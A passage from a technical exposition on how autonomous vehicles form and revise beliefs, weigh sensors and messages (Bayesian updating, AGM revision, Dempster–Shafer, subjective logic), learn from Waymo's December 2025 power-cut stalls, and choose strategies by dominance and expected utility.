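An invented example shows how much depends on the likelihoods. In it, Ego has a colour sensor that shows the right colour 80 per cent of the time at any distance, and slow and fast cars are equally common. (The errors of Rakow's own sensor depend on distance, not chance.) A red reading is four times as likely for a fast car as for a slow one, 0.8 against 0.2. If the errors are independent, each red reading multiplies the odds that the car is fast by four, so four red readings raise them from 1:1 to 4:1, 16:1, 64:1 and then 256:1.

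| Red readings in a row | P(fast), independent errors | P(fast), one shared fault | P(fast), some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.800 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

In the "one shared fault" column, one sensor in five has crossed wires and always swaps the colours, while the other four never err. A single reading is right 80 per cent of the time, but the second adds nothing because it always repeats the first. If Ego treated four such readings as independent, it would put the chance that Other is slow at 1 in 257, when the correct figure is 1 in 5.

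The last column combines the two problems. One sensor in ten permanently swaps colours, and every sensor also makes a random error in one reading out of eight, so a single reading is again correct with probability 0.8. More readings help at first because the random errors cancel out, but the probability can never rise above 0.9.

Ego can calculate correctly with a shared fault if it includes the fault in the state, much like the temperature in the sonar example. Its belief then covers four cases: a slow or fast car seen through a normal or crossed sensor. Ego can't learn whether the wires are crossed from more looks at the same car, since a fast car seen correctly and a slow car seen with swapped colours produce the same readings. It would need a different kind of evidence, such as a look at a road sign it knows is blue.

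### Was the belief wrong, or has the world changed?

If a new observation contradicts an old belief, the belief may have been wrong from the start, or the world may have changed since. Belief *revision* means correcting an old belief about the same situation, and belief *update* means changing a belief because the situation has changed. A standard example is a database that lists Table 7 in Office 1 and then receives the entry "Table 7 is in Office 2". A system that treats the new entry as an update concludes that someone has moved the table, while a system that treats it as a revision concludes that the old entry was a mistake. In the slow case, Ego revises its belief about Other's colour and updates its belief about Other's position, placing Other further along the road because a step has passed.

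The best-known rules for revision are the AGM postulates, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. They grew out of the philosophy of science, where a scientist may change her mind about the laws of physics but the laws stay the same. Three of the ideas in them matter for Ego:

- After learning p, the agent believes p.
- If p is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them and adds only p and whatever follows from the combination.
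- The new beliefs are free of contradiction unless p itself is contradictory.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed postulates for update in 1991. Here too the agent believes what it has learned, and its beliefs don't change if it already believed this. But if the agent considers several situations possible, it has to update each separately and then pool the results.

A simple case shows where the two sets of rules disagree. Ego believes that exactly one of two parking bays is occupied, then learns that the left bay is occupied. Under revision, Ego adds this to its beliefs, since the two are compatible, and infers that the right bay is free. Under update, Ego considers each possibility separately. If the left bay was already occupied, nothing has changed and the right bay is free. If the right bay was occupied, a second car must have parked on the left, and both bays are now full.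 Since both outcomes are possible, Ego doesn't know whether the right bay is free. Ego learns the same sentence in both cases but makes a different assumption about what it describes.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, give both procedures a common basis. They start with an agent that orders all possible runs of the world by plausibility. The order need not involve numbers, and the agent believes whatever is more plausible than its opposite. After each observation, the agent discards the runs that do not fit and leaves the order of the others as it was. This is *conditioning*, the same operation as in Bayes' theorem. Revision and update differ only in the assumptions with which the agent begins:

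| | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| How the facts may change | not at all | in any sequence |
| Initial order of the runs | any two runs are comparable | of two runs, the one with the smaller change at the first point of difference is more plausible |
| Effect of an observation | conditioning | conditioning |

Friedman and Halpern add that the difference between revision and update lies partly in the language. "Other is at x = 4" becomes false when Other drives on, but "Other is at x = 4 at time 0" stays true. If every statement specifies a time, its truth no longer changes, and update becomes very similar to revision. Rakow's realities already have this feature because they include the past, so Ego can believe without conflict that Other was at x = 4 and is now at x = 3.

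The initial order for update ranks a run as more plausible if its unusual events happen later, which can lead to odd conclusions. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a woman who parks her car with a full tank at time 1 and is indoors at time 2. At time 3 she finds the car where she left it, and at time 4 she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has a key and may well have used the car while she was indoors. But that would be an unusual event at time 2, whereas if the fuel simply vanished, nothing unusual happened until time 4. Under update, she therefore has to conclude that the fuel has just disappeared for no reason, and she cannot revise what she believed about time 2.

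The same preference would be dangerous for Ego. Without statement 4, Ego could treat the blue reading as a sign of a recent change. It would still believe that a fast car had set off from x = 4 and reached x = 2, and would conclude only that this car had just become slow and blue. A slow car at x = 2 moves to x = 1 in the next step, so the turn would look safe. But Other is actually at x = 3 and about to enter the junction. Ego would be right about Other's type and colour, but would still drive into a collision because its belief about the past was wrong. Statement 4 rules out this explanation, so Ego can accept the blue reading only by correcting its belief about the past, which also gives it the right position.

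Friedman and Halpern also found a weakness in the AGM postulates. According to the postulates, an agent's next beliefs depend only on its current beliefs and what it has just learned. An observation that confirms an existing belief therefore makes no difference, although it should make the belief harder to overturn. With the 80 per cent sensor and independent errors, one red reading followed by a blue one brings Ego back to 0.5, while three red readings followed by a blue one leave it at 0.94. Yet before the blue reading, Ego might have reported the same plain belief in both cases, "Other is fast". A belief formation that takes the whole history as input can distinguish the two cases, and so can one that stores probabilities, since these record how strong the evidence was.

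### Possibilities that cannot come back

Bayes' theorem multiplies the old probability of a state by a likelihood, so if the old probability is zero, the new one is also zero, whatever the evidence. If Ego initially assigns probability zero to fast cars, that probability will still be zero after a thousand red readings. In Belle and Levesque's logic, every world that develops from a world with weight zero also has weight zero, and the paper explicitly does not cover the revision of false beliefs.

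Ego's fifth hard belief creates this problem. In terms of probability, "the sensor shows red if and only if the car is fast" means that a slow car has no chance of producing a red reading and a fast car has no chance of producing a blue one. After the first red reading, the probability of a slow car is zero. When the sensor then shows blue, P(o) is zero too, and the formula would divide zero by zero. A Bayesian Ego with these likelihoods could not update its beliefs at the second step of Rakow's example.

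The breakdown at least makes the error visible. It is worse if the truth has probability zero but some false possibility still fits the readings. Suppose Ego is certain that Other starts at x = 4, and Other really starts at x = 5. Ego has no distance sensor, so none of its readings will ever contradict it. The formula keeps returning well-formed probabilities, all of them spread over worlds that are not the real one. (A later section looks at accidents that began with a false assumption built in by the designers.)

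Rakow's own Ego gets past the second step because her function F forms each belief afresh from the whole history. A possibility missing from one belief can therefore appear in the next, as the slow car did. But a possibility that the knowledge base excludes stays out of every knowledge-consistent belief until the system drops the statement that excludes it, which Rakow allows during a mission.

The simplest precaution is to give unlikely states a small probability instead of none, so that observations can still raise it. If Ego assigns fast cars a probability of one in a thousand, five red readings from the 80 per cent sensor are enough to make "fast" the more likely answer. From one in a million, it takes ten. These figures assume independent errors. If all the readings share one fault, they multiply the odds by four only once, and the initial one in a thousand stays below one in two hundred.

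Designers who do not want to assign numerical probabilities can rank the possibilities by plausibility. For both revision and update, Friedman and Halpern require that every consistent statement have more than the lowest plausibility, so that the agent does not rule out in advance anything it might truthfully observe. In their example, an agent looks for faults in an electrical circuit and prefers explanations with as few broken components as possible. If the test results fit a fault in component 1, a fault in component 3, or faults in both 2 and 7, the agent believes that either 1 or 3 is broken. If the next test contradicts both of those explanations, the agent turns to the smallest set of faults that fits every test so far.

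Ego could rank its realities by the number of sensor errors they contain. After "red, blue", every reality contains at least one error, assuming cars cannot change their type. Two realities contain only one error. In one, a slow car looked red at first, and in the other, a fast car looks blue now. If Ego considers errors more plausible at long range, it arrives at Rakow's corrected belief without having to treat the colour rule as both certain and broken.

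This only works if Ego ranks statements about the sensor separately from statements about the car. Friedman and Halpern assume that whatever the agent observes is true. If Ego recorded its readings as "Other is red" and "Other is blue", the two would contradict each other for a car that cannot change colour, and its beliefs would stay contradictory from then on. "The sensor showed red" and "the sensor showed blue" can both be true. (The AGM postulates do let an agent recover from contradictory beliefs. Friedman and Halpern regard this as a defect, because an agent that finds every situation completely implausible has no order left by which to choose a new belief.)

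A system can also check for signs that its model is wrong. If P(o), the probability the model assigned to the latest observation, is very small several times in a row, either something rare is happening or the model is missing something. A monitor that detects this could have the car slow down or drop the least certain of its hard beliefs. Ego's case shows the method's limit, because a monitor that observes only colours will not detect that Other started one tile further back.

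In Rakow's language, a knowledge base may also contain statements with B as well as K. If "B slow" holds at every state, each knowledge-consistent belief has to include at least one reality with a slow car, no matter how many readings point to a fast one. Ego can then never count on a turn to succeed, even when the approaching car really is fast. If goals require guaranteed success, each possibility that the designers keep open can rule out an action, so they have to exclude some possibilities that they cannot strictly rule out. A planner that works with probabilities can accept a small remaining chance that Other is slow. How small it has to be depends on how much worse a collision is than a missed turn.

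## Trusted outside sources and contradictory evidence

Other could end Ego's doubt about its type with a radio message. A traffic control centre, a digital map or a human operator can also supply facts beyond the reach of Ego's sensors. Ego cannot check most of these statements, so its designers have to decide how much weight Ego should give them.

### Taking a message at its word, or weighing it

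Rakow treats a received message as an observation, like a sensor reading, and observations can be false. Ego's history may contain "Other reports that it is fast" even when Other is slow. A message affects Ego's beliefs more if the knowledge base contains a rule about its sender, such as Rakow's example "If A promises to give way, I can rely on it." With this rule, A's promise eliminates every alternative reality in which A fails to give way.

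Suppose again glare has blinded Ego's colour sensor. Ego is at (2, 1), seven in ten oncoming cars are slow, and Other sends the message "I am fast". If Ego takes this as a hard belief, only the reality with a fast car remains, and in that reality the turn succeeds. If Ego treats the message as evidence, it needs a figure for how reliable such messages are. Suppose fast and slow cars both report their type correctly 95 per cent of the time. The message then multiplies the odds of fast to slow by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, from 3:7 to 57:7, and the probability that Other is fast rises from 0.3 to 0.89.

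Since Ego's goals require guaranteed success, a message can justify a turn only if Ego treats it as a hard belief. Using hard beliefs also means the designers don't have to assign a probability to a source's reliability, which they may have no data to estimate.

If Other is slow and its message is false, an Ego that holds "Other is fast" as a hard belief turns into Other's path, even with a working colour sensor. If Ego instead treats the message as uncertain evidence, later readings can counteract it. Suppose slow and fast cars are equally common, and the colour sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The false message puts the odds that Other is fast at 19:1, and each blue reading divides them by four. Ego gets two readings before it has to decide, and if both are blue, the probability that Other is fast falls to 0.54. A planner that weighs how bad a collision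 would be against how bad a missed turn would be would then drive straight on.

A false hard belief can also contradict a true one. Suppose Ego's knowledge base contains the rule about red and blue cars and also requires every belief to agree with the latest colour reading. If a control centre sends "Other is fast" while the sensor shows blue, no belief can satisfy the whole knowledge base. The designers have to decide in advance which statement Ego should drop.

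Map errors often arise because the road has changed since surveyors recorded it. A hard belief from a map therefore needs an expiry date or a rule about which sensors may overrule it.

### Keeping contradictory sources apart

In the Oldenburg group's highway example, with an obstacle ahead of car A and car B coming up from behind, A's radar shows that B is fast and its lidar shows that B is slow. If A entered both readings in its knowledge base as hard beliefs, it would have no possible world left. Damm and colleagues instead label each statement with its source:

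- radar: B is fast
- lidar: B is slow

A *belief atom* is a single source, such as a sensor, another car, an operational rule or even one of A's own goals. A has to accept either all of an atom's information or none of it. A group of atoms has all the information of its members and whatever follows from combining it. A *belief entity* is an atom or a selected group that is free of contradictions, so the group of radar and lidar, which has contradictory information, is not one. The *justification graph* records how entities are built, with arrows leading from each entity to its components and ending at the atoms.

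A gathers its evidence into groups that are as large as possible without becoming contradictory. This produces two groups, one with the radar reading and one with the lidar reading, and both include everything A has observed about the road. Each group stands for a set of possible worlds. In the first set B is fast, but the worlds differ on whether it was fast all along or has just accelerated, and on what is beyond the sensors' reach. In the second set B is slow. A considers both sets possible and looks for a plan that works in all of these worlds.

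An autonomous car, A, can leave contradictory evidence about the speed of another car, B, unresolved if one plan works whether B is fast or slow. For example, if A's only goal is to drive slowly and comfortably without a crash, it can stay in its lane until B has passed. But if A's goal is to get around an obstacle, and its preferred plan is to change lanes behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if B is slow, no single plan fits both cases. If B then sends a message that it is fast, and A trusts B more than its own sensors, A rules out every possible world in which B is slow and can plan to change lanes once B has passed.

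The labels help A work out what information to ask for. To trace why A believes something, a program adds the opposite statement to A's information and searches for a small set of statements that contradict each other. The labels on those statements show which sources led to the belief. If the sources are the radar and the lidar, A can infer that B's speed is the missing fact. After an accident, investigators could use the same labels to see which evidence the car relied on.

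The ranking is the weak point. Damm and colleagues order the sources by priority and assume that A trusts B more, but their procedure does not test whether B's message is true. Any fixed ranking can favour the wrong source, and a later section describes a lander that rejected a correct sensor.

### Four steps to an agreement

B's message about its speed is the first of four steps that Damm and colleagues propose. Each later step requires more cooperation and leaves the cars with less privacy, so A takes the steps in order and stops as soon as it finds a plan that works.

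| Step | What the cars share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | observations | B reports that it is fast. |
| 2 | strategies | B is still far off and might brake. A asks, and B replies that it will not slow down. |
| 3 | goals | B does not reveal its plans, but it agrees to adopt A's goal that B stay fast. |
| 4 | a decision about which goals to give up | A wants to change lanes at once and B wants to keep its speed. B has priority in the fast lane, so A waits. |

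In the fourth step, a function assigns a value to each combination of goals, and the cars choose the most valuable combination that they can achieve together. Damm and colleagues say that this function will have to reflect morality and law, but they do not specify it.

Only the first step settles a question of fact. In the second and third, A rules out possible worlds because B has committed to behaving a certain way in the future. Even if B's speedometer is perfect, B may still brake, for instance because an animal runs onto the road. A can rely on B's commitment only under a rule like Rakow's about promises to give way, and that rule can also be false.

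Damm and colleagues implemented the procedure in a Java program using Yices, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. They tested it on a toy model of a two-lane highway, where cars hop from one position to the next. Each variation of the model represented one consistent group of evidence. For each variation, the solver searched for a course of events in which A misses its goal. If there was none, A's plan was safe in that group of worlds. This shows that an existing solver can detect such conflicts in a small model. The paper reports no running times or success rates.

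The argument that the procedure always ends depends on two assumptions that Damm and colleagues call artificial. A's view of the road must not change while the program runs, and shared information may only remove worlds. The second assumption matters most if B's message is false, because A has then dropped the real world and further messages cannot bring it back.

### What the ranking leaves out

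A can also resolve the contradiction by Bayesian updating. In an invented example, slow and fast cars are equally common, errors are independent, radar and lidar are each right 90 per cent of the time, and B's messages are right 95 per cent of the time.

| Evidence | Odds of fast to slow | Probability that B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| radar shows fast | 9:1 | 0.90 |
| lidar shows slow | 1:1 | 0.50 |
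| B reports fast | 19:1 | 0.95 |

The two sensors cancel out, so B's message decides, as in the Oldenburg example. The two methods give different answers if radar and lidar both show that B is slow and B reports that it is fast. A strict ranking still favors B's message, but the calculation gives odds of 19:81 that B is fast, or a probability of 0.19. Two fairly good sources that agree can outweigh one better source, and a ranking of single sources does not account for this.

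The figure of 95 per cent also assumes that B is equally reliable about both speeds, but when a source has something to gain, its reliability depends on what it reports. If fast cars always report that they are fast, but half of the slow ones do too because it makes other drivers wait, the message "fast" only doubles the odds that a car is fast. With the two sensors cancelling out, that would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.67.

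### Zadeh's two doctors

A Bayesian calculation spreads each source's support over single possibilities. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976, lets a source assign some of its support to a whole set. A lidar in fog might assign 0.6 to "slow" and the remaining 0.4 to "slow, medium or fast", which amounts to "unknown". These numbers are called masses, and they add up to 1. Dempster's rule combines the masses m₁ and m₂ of two independent sources:

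m(X) = [sum of m₁(Y) · m₂(Z) over all pairs with Y ∩ Z = X] / (1 − c)

The conflict c is the sum of the products m₁(Y) · m₂(Z) over all pairs Y and Z that have no possibility in common. The rule discards these pairs and scales up the rest.

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised an objection that researchers still discuss. Suppose two doctors examine a patient. The first is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. The second is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 per cent. Their diagnoses overlap only on a tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict c is 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 and gives a belief of 1 that the patient has a tumour. Similarly, if car A used three speed levels, and its radar gave "fast" 0.99 and "medium" 0.01 while its lidar gave "slow" 0.99 and "medium" 0.01, the rule would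 give a belief of 1 that B was driving at medium speed.

Defenders of the rule reply that its result follows from the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by assigning it a mass of zero, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only the tumour is left. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the masses are used as likelihoods and all three illnesses are equally common beforehand. In 2005, Rolf Haenni argued that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the doctors. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a statistics package, shows a revised model in which the tumour has a probability of about 0.01 and the other two illnesses have 0.495 each.

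A common repair is *discounting*. If each doctor has a 1 per cent chance of being unreliable, every mass shrinks by 1 per cent, and the freed 0.01 goes to "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives the tumour 0.015 and the other two illnesses 0.49 each, so a small doubt about the sources reverses the conclusion. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* points out this sensitivity. It also notes that Shafer's theory requires the user to judge the sources' reliability as if their evidence were still unknown, so the doctors' disagreement cannot count as a sign that one of them is unreliable. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) instead estimates each source's unreliability from the conflict and discounts the source accordingly.

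Critics find discounting inadequate. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that the rule's basic defect remains whenever conflict stays high, and that users have no theoretical way to know beforehand when to trust the result. *DSmT*, a paper that advocates a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left Zadeh's original one open. That is true, but engineers face the modified problem, because no real sensor is reliable enough to rule out a possibility permanently.

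Yager's rule instead assigns the conflict to "unknown". When each doctor gives the favoured illness 90 per cent and the tumour 10, this leaves 0.99 on "any of the three" and 0.01 on the tumour, which is cautious but of little help in choosing a treatment. Averaging gives meningitis and concussion 0.45 each and the tumour 0.10. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh’s Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the question by designing a circuit in which two branches feed three lamps in the doctors' proportions. In a simulation, the combined currents matched the average. But currents in such a circuit add up, so the result was bound to resemble an average and is no evidence about how to combine testimony. Averaging also fails to raise confidence when independent sources agree. If two independent sensors are each 90 per cent sure that B is fast, the average stays at 0.90, while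 Bayes' theorem gives 0.99.

### Trust as a number

*Subjective logic*, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, builds discounting into every exchange of information. An opinion about a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability of the statement when nothing else is known. The opinion corresponds to the probability b + a · u.

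Ego also has an opinion about how trustworthy Other is. In the simplest version of trust discounting, Ego multiplies Other's belief and disbelief by its own belief that Other is trustworthy, and the rest becomes uncertainty. Suppose Other's opinion that it is fast is b = 0.95, d = 0, u = 0.05, and Ego's belief that Other is trustworthy is 0.8. Ego ends up with b = 0.76, d = 0 and u = 0.24. If three in ten cars are fast, the probability that Other is fast is 0.76 + 0.3 · 0.24 = 0.83. Each extra link in the chain discounts the opinion again, so if the message comes through a control centre and each link has a trust of 0.8, b falls to 0.61 and the probability to 0.73.

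If Ego has no trust in Other, its opinion becomes pure uncertainty and the probability returns to 0.3. Ego learns nothing, which is sensible if the source talks at random. But if a source is nearly always wrong, Bayes' theorem would treat its "fast" as strong evidence for "slow". Trust discounting is safe for Ego to use with unfamiliar sources, but it throws away useful information when a source's errors follow a known pattern, such as those of a colour sensor with crossed wires.

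### Several systems, one judgement

Cars that look at the same scene can pool what they see. *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, 2023) ranks four cars at a junction by their distance from a pedestrian and their viewing angle. One car outranks another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one, so if one is closer and the other has the better angle, neither outranks the other. The ranking changes as the cars move.

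Under the "most expert" rule, every car adopts the belief of the top-ranked car, so if that car is wrong, they all are. The majority rule gives every car one vote, including those that can barely see the pedestrian.

Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) compared such rules on artificial data in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*. They generated 20 systems with random quality scores and drew the systems' beliefs at random 100 times, with more errors for systems with lower scores. They also tried a "two experts" rule, under which a system changes a belief only if two better-ranked systems disagree with it. Before any exchange, 52.7 per cent of the beliefs were wrong.

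| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8% | 50% |
| Most expert | 50.4% | 3% |
| Two experts | 50.8% | 2% |

(These percentages cannot all refer to the total number of beliefs, because only 47.3 per cent of the beliefs were right to begin with and could have been spoiled. They are best read as a ranking of the rules.)

The majority rule did badly because the majority was usually wrong. The majority rule did better than the two-expert rule in a group whose members erred at most 22 per cent of the time, but every rule did more harm than good in a group with error rates of 80 to 95 per cent. The expert rules also had an advantage because the researchers assumed that better-ranked systems make fewer errors. That assumption may not hold on a real road, where the car closest to the pedestrian may have a dirty camera.

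Pooling gets harder when the questions are connected. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study groups that judge several related quantities, and find that taking the average or median of each one can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose three cars estimate how far away Other is, how fast it is driving and when it will arrive:

| | Distance | Speed | Arrival |
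|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s |
| Second car | 60 m | 20 m/s | 3 s |
| Third car | 30 m | 30 m/s | 1 s |
| Median | 30 m | 20 m/s | 2 s |

Each car's figures are consistent with one another, but the medians are not, since travelling 30 metres at 20 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds. The averages are also inconsistent. The cars could avoid the problem by pooling only distance and speed and calculating the arrival time from those. Dietrich and List also examine whether members can manipulate the result and whether it tracks the truth, and conclude that the median performs reasonably well overall, but imperfectly. It limits manipulation in this example because a car that wildly exaggerates one figure can move the median only as far as the next car's estimate, whereas it can move the average by any amount.

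### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to social media videos described by Mijares Torres (2025) in an article of the same title.

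Waymo's cars already had the right rule for dark traffic signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the event, explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver must stop first. But a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. Waymo does not say who answers these requests, though the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International says a human does. By Waymo's count, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that the delayed replies added to the congestion in some cases. It gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

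Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. A human who answers one car's question about one broken signal is a useful outside source. But a city-wide power cut causes many cars to send questions at once, when they are most likely to block the road while they wait. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, published a comment noting that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

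Waymo's remedy is to send its whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that the company was rolling out this update. A single outside report can then replace many separate requests, because it explains every dark signal in the area. Waymo has not said whether the cars treat this information as certain or weigh it against what their cameras show. This would matter when power returns street by street, because a car that still assumed a power cut could mistake a working signal hidden by glare for a dark one.

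## How a belief selects an action

Ego's rule for the junction is to turn if Other is fast and otherwise drive straight on. "Fast" could refer to the car on the road, the car that Ego believes is coming, or a car in one of Ego's simulations. Rakow defines a separate kind of strategy for each meaning.

### Three kinds of strategy

A *truth-observing strategy* chooses Ego's moves based on the true history of selected facts in the design-time world. In Rakow's example, the facts are Ego's position and Other's type. Ego could not follow this strategy because it has no sensor for Other's type. The strategy is a benchmark for how well a car with access to those facts could do.

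Ego follows a *belief-based strategy*, whose input is the history of Ego's beliefs. Sensor readings affect this strategy only through the beliefs they produce. If two series of readings produce the same series of beliefs, Ego makes the same moves in both cases.

A *possible-worlds strategy* runs only in Ego's simulations. It takes as input the history of states in an alternative reality. Each alternative reality specifies Other's type and position, so the simulated Ego can use facts that the real Ego cannot observe.

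In the slow case, the three strategies have these inputs when Ego reaches the junction:

| Strategy | Input at (2, 1) | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-observing | x = 1, slow; x = 2, slow | straight on |
| Belief-based | first the belief in a fast car, then the belief in a slow car | straight on |
| Possible-worlds | Ego (1, 1), Other x = 4, slow; Ego (2, 1), Other x = 3, slow | straight on |

Only the second row contains Ego's earlier mistake.

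After Ego chooses a plan in its simulations, it carries out only the first move and then simulates again. It can therefore start the slow case with a plan to turn and still drive straight on at the junction.

### Dominance over a list of goals

In Rakow's framework, Ego picks the best plan by comparing which goals each strategy guarantees. A strategy achieves the goal list down to rank n if n is the largest number for which every run it can produce meets goals 1 to n, whatever the environment does. Strategy s *dominates* strategy s′ if s achieves the list at least as far down as s′. A dominant strategy dominates every other strategy, though it may tie with some of them.

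For the two cars, the ranks are 1 for no disabled move, 2 for no collision and 3 for the turn:

| Strategy | Other slow | Other fast | Guaranteed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn only if Other is fast | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Never turn | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always turn | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Turn only if Other is slow | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Rakow presents the first strategy as dominant, because no strategy can achieve both the turn and freedom from collision when Other is slow. (In both 2022 and 2023, she writes that this strategy turns when Other is slow, but the mapping she gives turns when Other is fast, and only the mapping fits her goals.) It is dominant, as she says, but so is never turning. The definition ranks each strategy once for the whole design-time world, by its worst case, so the turn that the first strategy achieves when Other is fast doesn't count in its favour.

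The tie does less harm inside a belief. If Ego believes only in a fast car, turning gets down to rank 3 and driving straight on to rank 2, so Ego turns. If a belief contains several realities, Rakow's definition compares strategies in each reality separately. (The next section deals with beliefs that recommend two actions at once.)

However, the tie matters when Rakow compares Ego's actual performance with the benchmark. Suppose a belief formation made Ego believe that every oncoming car is slow. Given this belief, driving straight on would always be the best action, and Ego would guarantee rank 2, as the best truth-observing strategy does. Ego would be autonomous-decisive by Rakow's definition even though it would never enter the side road.

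Designers could prevent this by changing the third goal to fast → ◇ (yₑ = 3), "if Other is fast, Ego eventually turns". The first strategy then achieves all three goals in both cases, while never turning still reaches only rank 2. This works for one junction and two types of car, but with a catalogue of thousands of traffic scenarios, the designers would first have to find out which goals are achievable in each one.

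### Comparing strategies case by case

An older definition, from Damm and Finkbeiner's *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (2011), avoids the tie by comparing two strategies separately for each sequence of outside events. A strategy is *remorse-free dominant* if, in every such sequence, it gets at least as far down the goal list as any other strategy would. Under this definition, turning only if Other is fast beats never turning, because it does equally well against a slow car and better against a fast one. Damm and Finkbeiner prove that a strategy that dominates another case by case also dominates it by overall guarantee, but the two-car example shows that the reverse does not hold.

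Damm and Finkbeiner needed the finer comparison because often no strategy can guarantee anything. Their example is a driver-assistance system that should above all keep the car safe, and secondly avoid braking. One strategy never brakes, another brakes when a warning about an obstacle appears, and a third always brakes. None of them can guarantee safety, since a tyre may burst just after an obstacle appears, so all three tie at rank 0. Compared case by case, braking on a warning is the best of the three. Constant braking does worse when no obstacle appears, and never braking does worse when an obstacle is in the car's lane and the tyres hold.

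Sometimes the model leaves the outcome open even when the outside events are fixed. The definition then compares the worst outcomes. To justify this, Damm and Finkbeiner describe an aircraft that approaches an airport in strong shear wind. An autopilot without a wind sensor attempts a landing, which may succeed or end in a crash. An autopilot with a sensor aborts the approach and gives up any chance of landing. Damm and Finkbeiner prefer the second, although the first might have been lucky. (In their introduction they apply a stricter standard. They find no best strategy in a simpler model without lanes, where the obstacle may turn out to be in the other lane. By worst outcomes, braking on a warning would be best there too.)

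Comparing strategies case by case may not produce a winner. If glare has blinded Ego's colour sensor, Ego can only turn every time or drive straight on every time. Turning is better against a fast car and worse against a slow one, so neither strategy is remorse-free dominant. Comparing them by overall guarantee does produce a winner, which is driving straight on.

*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) shows that, for a single goal, a remorse-free strategy exists if and only if there is a unique minimal assumption about the environment under which the goal is achievable. For example, a car at a fork may have to choose between two branches before it can see which one is blocked. Either choice works on the assumption that the chosen branch is clear. Neither of these two assumptions includes the other, so there is no unique minimal assumption, and the car may have reason for remorse whichever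 way it goes.

With a single goal, a remorse-free dominant strategy can also be reckless. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022) allows a dominant strategy to miss its goal whenever every other strategy would have missed it in the same situation. Suppose the blinded Ego's only goal were "turn without a collision". Turning every time would be dominant, because it succeeds against fast cars and no strategy succeeds against slow ones. Ego could drive into every slow car and do no worse than a car that goes straight on. A ranked list of goals prevents this by making a collision worse than a missed turn. The paper also describes a related method, good-enough synthesis, in which designers mark parts of the goal as strong. The strategy must satisfy those parts even when the whole goal is out of reach, so "no collision" would be an obvious part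 to mark.

Such strategies can also fail when several systems follow them at once. In Finkbeiner and Passing's example, two programs share the goal that each of them eventually sends a message. Waiting for the other to send first is dominant for each program, because if the other never sends, the shared goal fails anyway. But if both wait, neither ever sends. Two copies of Ego at a narrow bridge could get stuck in the same way. This can happen only with goals that require something to occur eventually, like Ego's turn. When the goal is to prevent something, such as a collision, dominant strategies remain dominant in combination. Finkbeiner and Passing's solution is *delay-dominance*, which allows a strategy to make a step without progress only if every alternative would eventually have to make such a step too. Under this rule, sending at once beats waiting.

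All these definitions still require Ego to prepare for anything that the environment can do. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) notes that assuming a hostile environment is popular because it is simple and safe. A strategy that wins against a hostile environment also wins against one that merely pursues its own aims. The paper also describes a milder assumption, which excludes any strategy of the environment that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one situation. Ego then has to succeed only against the remaining strategies. If both sides reason this way and each finds a strategy that succeeds against those remaining, both achieve their objectives.

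### Weighing outcomes by probability

None of the comparisons so far uses probabilities, so a slow car counts just as much whether it turns up half the time or once in a million times. A planner with a probabilistic belief can account for the difference. It assigns each outcome a number, called its *utility*. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*, and the planner chooses the action with the highest sum.

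Suppose a safe turn is worth +1 to Ego, a collision −100 and driving straight on 0. (These values are invented.) If p is the probability that Other is fast, then

expected utility of turning = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−100) = 101p − 100

Turning is better than driving on if its expected value is above 0, which means that p, the probability of "fast", must be greater than 100/101, or about 0.990. Equivalently, the odds of fast to slow must be greater than 100:1, the ratio of the loss from a collision to the gain from a turn.

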